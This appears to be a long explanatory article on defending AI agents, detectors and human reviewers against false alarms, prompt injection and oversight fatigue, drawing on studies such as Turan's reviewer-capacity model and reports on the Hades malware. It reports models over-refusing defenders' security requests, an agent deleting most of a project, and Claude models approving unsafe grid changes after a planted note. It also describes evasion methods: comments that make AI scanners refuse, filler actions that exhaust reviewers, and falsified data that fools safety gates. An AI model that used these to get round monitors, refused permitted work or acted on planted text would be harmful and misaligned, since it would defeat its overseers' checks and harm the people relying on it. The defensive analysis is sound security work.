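Two other remedies did poorly. A classifier that screens for prompt injections scored the planted text below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for classic injections. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the planted checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the online shop, checks took about 28 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 7 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

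Guards that give short answers seem harder to slow down. One guard for desktop agents was trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict. The researchers slowed it down 14-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which planted text alone apparently could not do. Designers can also keep strangers' text away from the guard, as Anthropic does by removing web pages and files from what auto mode's classifier reads. But a detector that looks for injections has to read that text, so a short, fixed answer format is the better protection for it.

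### What decides the damage

Posting a comment takes an attacker the same effort however the system responds, but the damage can vary enormously. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each carries out 20 tasks a day in four sessions of five. One morning, five of the agents read the supplier's page during their first task, and the detector flags a comment that a visitor left there.

| What the flag stops | Tasks stopped or disrupted |
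|---|---|
| The comment only | 0 |
| The email that each of the five agents was about to send | 5 |
| The five sessions | 25 |
| The five users' accounts, for the day | 100 |
| A service that every agent needs, for the day | 10,000 |

The harm grows in proportion to how long a restriction lasts. If the five accounts stay suspended for a working week, the attacker stops 500 tasks instead of 100. A comment also does far more harm on a page that a thousand agents read than on an obscure one.

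An anonymous visitor can keep planting text to trigger false alarms at almost no risk, while an employee who edits an internal document is named in its edit history. Flags on text from anonymous sources are therefore easier to provoke and harder to trace, which is a reason to let them restrict other people's work less.

A sensible standard is that planting text shouldn't give anyone more power to stop work than they already had. A supplier can take down its own page at any time, so a system that refuses to read the page after a flag gives the supplier no new power. A visitor who comments on the page can't take it down, so the system should discard only the comment, if it can separate it from the rest. Neither of them could otherwise suspend a user's account, so a flag on their text shouldn't cause a suspension.

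### Keeping the effects of a flag small

Quarantining the flagged text comes closest to this standard. If the detector scans the supplier's page before the agent reads it, the system can withhold the comment, tell the user, and let the agent summarise the rest. If the flag arrives after the agent has read the comment, the agent may already be under the attacker's control. The system also has to remove the comment from the agent's history and go back to an earlier point in the task, or narrow the agent's permissions until the session ends. Even if the detector missed a second injection on the page, the user still has to approve the email under the baseline controls.

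The system has to identify a text's source by the location it fetched the text from. If it relies on the origin stated in the text, an attacker can sign a planted comment with a competitor's name and get that competitor's material quarantined, much as attackers in 1998 could forge an address. Quarantining an entire website because of one comment repeats the mistake of the systems that reprogrammed routers.

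Restrictions should also expire. When one lapses, the controls return to the baseline, so expiry doesn't break the tighten-only rule. If a flag suspends email for ten minutes instead of a day, an attacker needs 144 flags to keep email suspended for the whole day, and that many flags from one source are easy to notice. But expiry helps little if the flagged text stays in the agent's history or on a page that the agent keeps fetching, because the detector will flag the text each time it scans it. Claude likewise kept refusing while the test string remained in the conversation.

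An operator can also limit how many restrictions one source can cause, say to three a day. Once a source reaches the limit, it is safer to stop reading it for the rest of the day than to ignore further flags, because an attacker could use up the limit with decoys and then plant a real injection that faces only the baseline controls. The agents lose that source, but the attacker can't use it to stop anything else. Such a limit works only if new sources are hard to get, because someone who can register a hundred accounts has a hundred separate limits. Operators may therefore also need an overall cap on interruptions, especially if flags go to human reviewers, whom an attacker could overwhelm.

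### A monitor that attackers could trigger at will

There is little evidence about how well these defences work. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that an attacker's success rate at causing false alarms fell from 52.9% to 4.6%, but it uses "false alarm" in a different sense, so this result does not show that a monitor can resist the false alarms discussed here.

ConfGuard monitors an AI agent that schedules maintenance for machines such as jet engines. A model estimates each machine's remaining life from its sensor readings, and ConfGuard checks whether the estimate is physically possible. Remaining life can't rise as a machine wears out, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle of use. If an estimate breaks these rules by more than a set margin, the decision goes to a human planner.

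A "false alarm" in the study is an unnecessary maintenance order for a healthy machine. The attacker causes one by slightly altering the sensor readings without triggering the monitor. A single such change could work on 4.6% of readings from healthy machines, compared with 52.9% under a simple range check. The 4.6% is therefore closer to a miss rate than a false positive rate. An attacker who shifted the readings gradually could still succeed on 63.8% of them.

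Arunkumar and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to trigger the monitor. On simulated engine data, the attack caused 96.1% of decisions to be escalated to a human planner, compared with 2.7% without an attack. At an assumed $45 per escalation, it cost the operator about $43 per decision, and the agent did almost no useful work. The researchers acknowledge that ConfGuard does not defend against this attack.

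The researchers point out that such an attack is at least easy to notice. That helps only if someone is watching, as the twelve-hour search for the Claude test string shows. They suggest comparing the escalation rate across all machines with its normal level, but they have not tested this, and it could miss a narrow attack. An attack on one machine in a fleet of 100 raises the overall rate only from 2.7% to about 3.6%, still below the researchers' 5% target. That machine's own rate jumps to about 96%, whereas nine out of ten machines in the undisturbed test data stayed below 8%. Operators should therefore count flags both in total and for each machine, or for each page and account in the case of an office agent.

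Their other suggestion, also untested, is to limit escalations per machine. Once a machine reaches its limit, the operator has to either let the agent act on readings the monitor has flagged or leave the machine without maintenance decisions. Either choice could be dangerous if the machine really is about to fail.

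## When the detector fails or blocking is the dangerous choice

An attacker may also trigger a false alarm to silence a second check. In June 2026, security companies found malware that seems designed to do this. The malware, known as Hades, was in packages on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers share code, and it steals access keys and other secrets from developers' computers. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the malware's main file begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text likely to set off a model's safety rules. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes the comment as a request for biological and nuclear weapons.

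A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the request has no effect on the malware. The attacker aims it at language models that scan packages for malicious code and wants them to refuse. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, called it an effort to stop automatic AI analysis.

### How a refusal becomes a pass

The attack depends on four steps:

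1. A scanner sends the file to a language model and asks whether the code is malicious.
2. A safety filter mistakes the comment for a real request for weapons and stops the response.
3. The scanner receives no verdict on the code below the comment.
4. The scanner's software treats the missing verdict as "nothing found", and the package passes.

The filter in step 2 raises a false alarm, since the operator asked for a malware check, not a weapon. That alarm restricts the model, as the filter's designers intended. The security failure comes in step 4, when the software treats the lack of an alarm as permission.

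Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists two ways to defeat such a scanner, triggering a refusal and persuading the model to report that the package is clean. The Hades file also contained text that tried the second. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions a third method, in which a package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious code. ESET also found a request for nuclear weapons guidance in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

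None of these reports shows how often a refusal let malware through. Socket expects the trick to work only on weak scanners that rely mainly on a language model, and notes that pattern matching and monitoring a program's behaviour still work. Tom's Hardware cites one user who gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and saw the chat pause, a test it calls "by no means scientific". A paused chat doesn't show that any scanner would have passed the package.

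Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested similar tricks in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* by adding inert text, including text about weapons, to ordinary code. In all seven tests, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the additions as dead code or prompt injection, and they didn't affect its analysis. But when the code contained readable functions that behaved like malware, the model refused to help in all three runs. A scanner's model could therefore refuse to analyse genuine malware even if the attacker planted no text.

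In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI scanners. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text has to be readable to work, so a scanner can also search for it and treat it as a warning sign.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports a larger test with 100 malicious scripts, seven models and 18,400 calls. The researchers added comments describing the code as harmless. When those comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected only 53% of the scripts. For files over 3 megabytes, detection fell to 12–18% whatever the comments contained, partly because the files were too long for the models to read in full. A verdict on part of a file doesn't cover the rest, so software should record the unread part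 as unchecked.

### What a missing verdict should mean

Zscaler recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. More generally, a missing verdict should count as either a flag or "not checked". Under the tighten-only rule, "not checked" leaves the baseline controls in place. For example, if a company requires a person to approve every new package, that requirement still applies when the scanner returns nothing.

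If the baseline lets developers install anything, an unchecked package can be installed just like one that passed, so a missing verdict needs to count as a flag. The company could also strengthen the baseline with a waiting period before anyone can install a newly released package, as Zscaler suggests. This gives researchers time to find malware and works even if the scanner is down.

The reason for a missing verdict also matters. If 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner gives no answer for 20% of malicious files but only 0.1% of harmless ones, then by Bayes' theorem a missing verdict raises the chance that a file is malicious from 0.01% to about 2%, which justifies a closer look. An outage at the company that runs the model produces missing verdicts for all files, so it isn't evidence about any particular file. Operators can reasonably treat a refusal or crash on one file as a flag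 and a general outage as "not checked", provided they have a baseline they are willing to rely on. But they should first rule out that an attacker caused the outage, for instance with text that makes a reasoning guard run for a long time.

Counting refusals as flags gives attackers another way to deny service. This does little harm when the text that triggers the refusal is in a malicious package, because the attacker only gets their own package blocked. In a shared document, the same text could stop other people's work unless the system quarantines only the planted text.

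### Four tools without a working detector

Open-source tools differ in what they do when a detector is missing or broken. The table covers four of them, based on Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security* (for its Agent Governance Toolkit), Director-AI's *Prompt-injection & jailbreak input guard*, OpenParallax's *Tier 1 — Classifier* and Harn's source code.

| Tool | Failure | Response |
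|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The detector has an internal error | Reports a critical threat |
| Director-AI | The neural model can't load | Logs a warning and relies on fixed text patterns |
| Harn | The neural model is missing or can't load | Relies on a built-in list of suspicious signs |
| OpenParallax | Both classifiers are unavailable | Allows the action |

Microsoft's toolkit fails closed, so it blocks inputs when the detector hits an error and becomes less available, as fail-closed systems usually do. A badly written search pattern can cause an error, and since operators can add their own patterns, one mistake could block legitimate inputs until somebody fixes it. An attacker who finds a text that exhausts the detector's resources could block work on purpose. The toolkit also marks the input as an injection when the detector fails, so an operator who counts flags will count these errors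 as attacks.

Director-AI keeps running, but with a much weaker detector. On a public collection of real jailbreak attacks, its patterns and neural model together caught 74.9%, but the patterns, which are all that remain, caught none on their own. According to the documentation, the guard "never silently disappears", which is true in the sense that the server logs a warning.

Suppose the detector misses 25.1% of attacks, and attacks succeed at the illustrative rates used earlier, which were 80% under relaxed controls, 30% under the baseline and 5% under tightened controls. While the model works, 11.3% of attacks succeed with a tighten-only detector and 23.8% with one that also relaxes controls. If the model fails to load and the patterns miss every attack, those rates rise to 30% and 80%, the same as when an attacker can always evade the detector.

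Harn, which also falls back to a weaker built-in detector, tries to load the neural model only once each time the program runs, to avoid repeatedly reading a very large file. A brief fault during loading can therefore leave the weaker detector in use until someone restarts the program. Harn records which detector produced each score, so an operator who checks the records can spot the change.

OpenParallax runs both a neural classifier and a set of text patterns and follows the stricter result. If only the classifier is missing, it uses the patterns alone. When the developers tried that setup as a default, attacks in three categories went from never succeeding to succeeding between 92% and 100% of the time, so the developers reversed the change.

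If both classifiers are unavailable, OpenParallax returns "allow" with a confidence of 0.5, so an action that no policy rule covers goes ahead without any check. Under the default policy, a separate language model still reviews emails, web requests and file changes, including the email in the running example. In its fail-closed mode, OpenParallax blocks the action if a classifier stage breaks but allows it if the stage was never installed.

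The "allow" result lists its source as "none", which is enough to identify the action as unchecked. But according to the documentation, the next stage treats it like any other "allow". A separate "not checked" result would let that stage apply the baseline or send the action to the language model.

### When refusing an action causes harm

Failing closed is safe only if it is safe to stop. Blocking an email usually does little damage, but if the blocked action would have shut down a malicious program, that program can do more harm every minute it keeps running.

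Johann Rehberger's August 2026 demonstration against Claude Code included such a case. Claude was asked to summarise a website. It downloaded an archive and wrote a program to decode the contents, and that program unintentionally ran the attacker's code. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each step looked reasonable on its own, so a classifier that judges one action at a time had little reason to block any of them. Willison reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command.

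This happened in only a few runs of a small experiment. Adlam notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that Rehberger tested each variant of the attack only five times. The accounts don't explain the refusal. One possible reason is that auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the contents of files or Claude's explanations, so it may have been unable to distinguish the malware from a program the user needed.

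The tighten-only rule would not have prevented this. It ranks controls by how much authority they leave the agent, so blocking is always the strictest response. This ranking doesn't account for harm that continues because the agent did nothing.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If stopping the wrong process would cost $100 of lost work, and leaving malware running would cost $10,000, then allowing the command is the better choice whenever the chance that the process is malware exceeds

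100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

A classifier that demands strong evidence before it allows a command would get this decision wrong most of the time.

### Refusals that hinder defenders

Refusals can also get in the way of people who are defending a system. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes a study of 2,390 real requests to language models from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders. The models refused 12.2% of them, and the rate depended heavily on the task:

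| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as common when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Defenders and attackers describe the same programs and weaknesses, so defenders need these words too. Saying that they had permission made defenders more likely to be refused. When the researchers removed such statements from a set of prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

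Guzmán Lorenzo found a similar effect in a small test. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to work on a piece of harmless code in all five runs when the prompt presented the task as security work, but in only one of five when the prompt gave a practical reason.

The competition data contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show how many attacks the same refusals would prevent. An attacker can also claim to be a defender, so a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to misuse. Campbell proposes establishing permission through the system, for example with a verified account, rather than through words in the prompt.

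*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) warns that autonomous defensive agents, unlike people, can't respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question or asking a colleague. If such an agent depends on a model that refuses to analyse malware, the investigation may stop.

### A protected path for stopping, undoing and reporting

Actions that stop, undo or report harm therefore need a path of their own, which a flag can't close. The path has to be narrow, because a hijacked agent could use it too. For an office or coding agent, it might look like this:

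| Action | Limit | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | Only processes that the agent started in this session, directly or indirectly | Abandon its own task |
| Undo a change | Only the agent's own changes in this session, with a copy kept | Remove its own work until someone restores it |
| Report a problem | A fixed form sent to a fixed recipient, with a cap on repeats | Send a few false reports |

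These limits would have covered Rehberger's case, because a program that Claude wrote had started the malicious process. They give an attacker very little new power, since a hijacked agent can already abandon its task or do it badly. The report needs a fixed format because a free-text message could carry stolen data.

The designer should put these permissions in the baseline, so they apply whether or not a detector raises a flag. The tighten-only guarantee still holds, but the system loses the extra protection a flag might have brought for the few actions on the protected path.

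Other safeguards can accidentally block emergency requests. To avoid overwhelming reviewers, Microsoft's toolkit can automatically deny an agent's approval requests after five in one minute. If an agent has reached that limit, the toolkit would also deny a request to stop a runaway process. Emergency requests should have a separate limit.

The agent will not be able to stop some sources of harm, such as a malicious process that another user started. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or another isolated environment and monitoring them. The operator, or a simple monitoring program, can then shut down the whole environment from outside without relying on the agent or needing a classifier to allow it.

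### Voting among detectors

Safety engineers have long used several detectors in case one fails, for instance when deciding whether to shut down a chemical plant. Let *p* be the chance that a detector misses a real danger and *s* the chance that it trips on a harmless situation. If the detectors err independently, the whole system's chances of a miss and a false alarm depend on how many detectors must trip before it acts.

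When either of two detectors can trip the system, it misses a danger only if both detectors miss it, which has probability *p*². It trips falsely if at least one detector does, which has probability 2*s* − *s*², or about 2*s*. When two of three detectors must trip, the system misses a danger if at least two of them miss it, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*². The probability of a false trip is similarly about 3*s*².

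The table uses *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01. The last two columns apply the exact formulas to the earlier example of a million inputs that include 100 attacks.

| Detectors that must flag | Miss rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, used alone | 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 19,898 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 19 | 100 |
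| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 | 298 |

Two-of-three voting does well on both kinds of error. About a quarter of its flags are genuine, compared with fewer than 1% for a single detector. It fits the tighten-only rule as long as a vote of "no flag" leaves the baseline unchanged.

Voting also shows why it matters how a system counts a missing verdict. If one of the three detectors crashes and the system counts its missing verdict as "no flag", both remaining detectors must flag an attack for the system to catch it, and the miss rate rises to 19%. If the system counts the missing verdict as a flag, a flag from either remaining detector is enough. The miss rate then falls to 1%, but the false positive rate rises to about 2%.

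### Why one crafted input can defeat several detectors

The formulas assume that one detector's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is wrong when a single event causes several failures, such as a flood that disables three pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. When several detectors read the same text, that text can cause more than one of them to fail.

Even a modest overlap in what detectors miss removes much of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each detector still misses 10% of attacks, but 5% of attacks fool all of them and the other misses are independent. Acting on a flag from either of two detectors then misses about 5.3% of attacks, compared with 1% if all misses were independent. Two-of-three voting misses about 5.8% instead of 2.8%. An attacker who discovers what the 5% have in common can use it every time, and the miss rate then approaches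 100% however many detectors are used.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured this kind of failure in a simulated power grid with many solar installations. An AI agent proposes to let some of them export more electricity. Before the change takes effect, a safety gate uses a model of the grid to check whether the voltage would stay within its limits. The agent and the gate both rely on data the installations report, so if an attacker falsifies those data, the agent proposes an unsafe change and the gate approves it.

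Without an attack, the gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the test. When an attacker carefully falsified the data, the gate approved 95% of them, even though it included a check for bad data. Asking the same installations for new readings only lowered this to 94%, because the attacker could falsify those too.

Xia then added voltage readings from up to four electricity meters that the attacker didn't control. The gate approved 58% of unsafe requests when it only checked whether the readings were consistent with its own estimate, because the attacker could keep the discrepancies small. It approved 3.2% when it used the readings to recalculate whether the requested change was safe. Adding a test that made part of the change and measured the response lowered this to 3.1%.

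The improved gate rejected 22% of safe requests, although all of these were within 1% of the voltage limit by design. Rejection is fairly harmless here because the installations continue at their current output. The protection was weaker against attackers who adapted to it. An early version approved 87% of unsafe requests under one such attack because it still used falsified data to predict the effect of a change. After Xia fixed this, the gate approved 20% under adaptive attacks. Mistakes in the grid's records also remained a common cause of failure, because the meters inherited the same wrong labels as the rest of the model.

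Xia also let Claude models decide without any gate but with access to the meters. The models caused no violations on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, mostly because they chose to check the meters. But when Xia added a note claiming that verification was unnecessary, they approved three unsafe requests in full. The independent meter readings protected the grid only when the models checked them, which is a reason to make the check compulsory.

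When an agent reads a supplier's page, three classifiers that all scan that page rely on the same evidence, like the gate that queried the same installations twice. Comparing the email's recipient with the user's original request uses evidence that the page's author can't change. In the Hades case, a scanner that runs the package in isolation and monitors what it does doesn't depend on the comment. It can still fail, since the malware reportedly deletes itself when it detects such an environment, but the attacker has to defeat two different kinds of check. A human reviewer adds independent evidence only if they look at more than the agent's own account of what it read.

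## Whether more human review makes a system safer

When a flagged action is sent to a person, the reviewer either stops it or lets it go ahead as it would have without review. A needless request causes a short delay, but critics of frequent approval requests argue that it also uses some of the reviewer's attention, so little may be left when a real attack arrives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Reviewers who face too many requests come to trust the system's output, then approve by reflex, and may lose the skills they need to judge it. Nobody may notice until something goes wrong. The criticism applies only to responses that need a person, not to blocks or narrower permissions.

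### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, quantified the criticism. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately hard to judge. They included disguised attacks, harmless commands that look alarming, and ambiguous actions such as installing a software package.

A guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the rest. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the others went to a reviewer. Turan assigned these costs to each outcome:

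| Turan's label | Cost if it runs automatically | Cost if it goes to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Letting all 125 actions run would incur an average penalty of 14.5 per action, compared with 0.58 for sending them all to a reviewer. If an action is either safe or one to block, review has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. The policy with the lowest penalty was therefore to escalate almost everything. The guard was also poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly every safe one. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a smaller one would favour fewer reviews.

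The cost table assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Turan then substituted one who tires:

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, *l* is the number of reviews so far, counting the current one, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything for the first *C* reviews, then gets two percentage points worse with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the 45th review is 20 over the limit, so

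*r* = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6

and a dangerous action has a 40% chance of getting through. From the 65th review onwards, that chance is 80%.

A dangerous action can now get through because the guard doesn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Raising the share of actions escalated reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. Turan tried different thresholds and counted both kinds:

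| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the system was safer when 45 of the 125 actions ran without review than when all 125 were escalated. Escalating everything was still far better than escalating nothing, which would have let every dangerous action through.

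An operator shouldn't treat 64% or 72% as a target. Two-thirds of Turan's actions counted as dangerous because the dangerous group included every action that needed approval. Where attacks are rare, a good guard would escalate a much smaller share of actions.

### Burying one attack under routine requests

An attacker can tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless "filler" actions, and set the reviewer's capacity at 25.

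A cautious policy escalates 88% of routine actions, so after 50 fillers the reviewer has handled 44 requests. The attack is the 45th, and it succeeds 40% of the time, as calculated above. With more fillers, its success rate rises to 80%. A second policy uses a higher threshold and escalates only 26% of routine actions. Under this policy, the attack always fails until the attacker has sent about 100 fillers. Its success rate is 10% at about 110 fillers and reaches 80% by about 250.

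The second policy forces the attacker to send more than three times as much filler, but the simulation omits a drawback. Both results assume that the guard escalates the malicious action. The cautious policy escalates anything that scores 10 or more, while the second policy starts at 35, so an attack that scores 20 would reach a reviewer only under the cautious policy. Under the second policy, an attacker who can disguise an action well enough to score below 35 doesn't need to flood the reviewers.

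### How much of this Turan measured

The guard's scores are real, but the fatigue curve is an assumption, because no people took part as reviewers in the study. Turan says that the main result, in which safety rises and then falls as escalation increases, follows from the shape of the curve. The result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

The assumption that a reviewer starts out perfect is also unrealistic. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study started below the 20% minimum in Turan's model and still got worse as they answered more prompts.

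The labels are one person's judgement. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority view matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

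A better guard would reduce the need for review, but a stronger model helped only a little here. Averaged over all thresholds, about 37% of the actions the guard let through were dangerous when Haiku scored them, and 35% when Anthropic's larger Sonnet did. If the guard had let actions through at random, about 66% would have been dangerous.

### What people do when requests pile up

Some users turn off approval requests when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 were confirmed cases of harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

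User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A user who has turned the prompts off stops no dangerous actions, which is worse than Turan's tired reviewer, who still stops one in five.

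In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Even a well-rested reviewer who sees only the command can approve a harmful script, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't solve this problem.

Zhong and colleagues counted reports of trouble and did not survey users. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the figures can't show how many users turn prompts off or how much that raises their risk. The researchers also labelled only 100 reports by hand before an AI agent did much of the labelling, and they reviewed its output.

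Security operations centres, where analysts check alarms from an organisation's computers, have had this problem for much longer. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not.

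The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Many of these alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the activity correctly matches the detector's rule but is legitimate. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

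Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms can cause burnout and make analysts less responsive. They point to the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool had raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. But the researchers recorded what analysts think about alarms and did not measure how many attacks analysts miss as alarms increase.

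Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, measured analysts' performance on simulated alarms. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The second group's median precision (the share of the alarms they called real that were real) was 47% lower, and they were 40% slower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

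Precision could have fallen without fatigue, because a larger share of the second group's alarms were false. An analyst who confirms 80% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, a drop of about half with no change in skill. The slower work matters more for capacity, because reviewers who take longer on each alarm review fewer in a day. The result for attacks caught is evidence against the simple claim that false alarms make people miss attacks, but it doesn't rule out a decline over a longer period or with many more false alarms.

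Reviewers make mistakes even with a normal workload. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the right decision 83% of the time but could seldom justify it correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

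### When one more review does harm

How quickly people tire decides whether Turan's result matters in practice. Suppose a reviewer takes on one extra action that has a probability *q* of being dangerous, and would catch it with probability *r*. On average, the extra review prevents *q*·*r* dangerous actions. It also lowers the reviewer's reliability by *s* on each of the *N* reviews that follow. If each of those has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the reviewer misses *s*·*N*·*p* more of them. The extra review makes the system less safe if

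*q*·*r* < *s*·*N*·*p*

In Turan's model, *s* is 0.02 once the reviewer is over capacity. If 20 reviews remain and *r* is 0.6, an extra review does harm when the action being reviewed is less than two-thirds as likely to be dangerous as the later actions.

Real reviewers may tire more slowly. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, or 0.12 percentage points per reading. At that pace, with 20 reviews to come and *r* at 72%, an extra review does harm only if the action is at least 30 times less likely to be dangerous than the later actions.

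Differences that large are common when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 1 in 112 flagged inputs was an attack, compared with about 1 in 99,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who had to check an unflagged input before 20 flagged ones would therefore catch fewer attacks, even if they tired as slowly as the radiologists did. This supports the critics of frequent approval requests, since many of the baseline controls' requests are for unflagged inputs. Reviewing a genuine flag before 20 routine requests is usually worth the attention. An attacker's decoy cannot be the real attack, so reviewing it always does harm once the reviewer has started to tire.

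Fatigue doesn't always make people more lenient. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A reviewer who tired in this way would refuse more harmless actions, which would make the system less available but wouldn't by itself let attacks through.

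### Giving reviewers only the work they can do well

Computer scientists have designed systems that account for a reviewer's limits. These systems build on "learning to defer", in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most earlier versions assumed the person is equally reliable all day.

FALCON, the system Zhang and colleagues built, assigns each new case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. It models people as improving during a short warm-up and then declining, for example from 80% accuracy to a peak of 95% and eventually towards 50%. It is trained by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final decision and penalties that keep the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. In tests on four sets of images, its average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work was 0.9 to 3 percentage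 points higher than that of the best competing method. On one of these sets, its lead was 5 points when the person tired quickly and 0.8 points when the person barely tired. The people were simulated, and their mistakes were random. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a fraud detection system that divides cases among a team. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, looking for the best expected result without exceeding anyone's quota. The tests used alerts about synthetic bank account applications and nine simulated analysts. With mistakes weighted so that a missed fraud counts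 as 1, DeCCaF reduced their total by 8.4% on average. In one of the six scenarios, the total was 3.4 per 100 cases, compared with 4.0 when cases were assigned at random. In another, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. DeCCaF doesn't model fatigue, so it assumes an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the quota as on the first.

Mou and colleagues do not assume a particular fatigue curve. Their system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were correct and defers to the person less when mistakes start to appear. In simulations it beat standard methods that ignore time. But it needs feedback on whether those decisions were correct, and a user who approves a well-hidden data theft may never find out. Operators could instead insert harmless test cases with known answers, but reviewing those would also use the person's attention.

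FALCON and the system by Mou and colleagues both give the program more decisions as the human reviewer's performance declines. This breaks the tighten-only rule if the program can then clear an action that the baseline sends to a person. To keep the rule, an operator can use the same methods to choose which flags deserve a person's attention, while keeping every human approval that the baseline requires. None of the three was tested against an attacker who sends cases to exhaust the reviewers.

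### How a shared reviewer breaks the guarantee

The tighten-only guarantee holds only if escalations don't weaken the baseline, and Turan's model shows how much a shared reviewer can weaken it.

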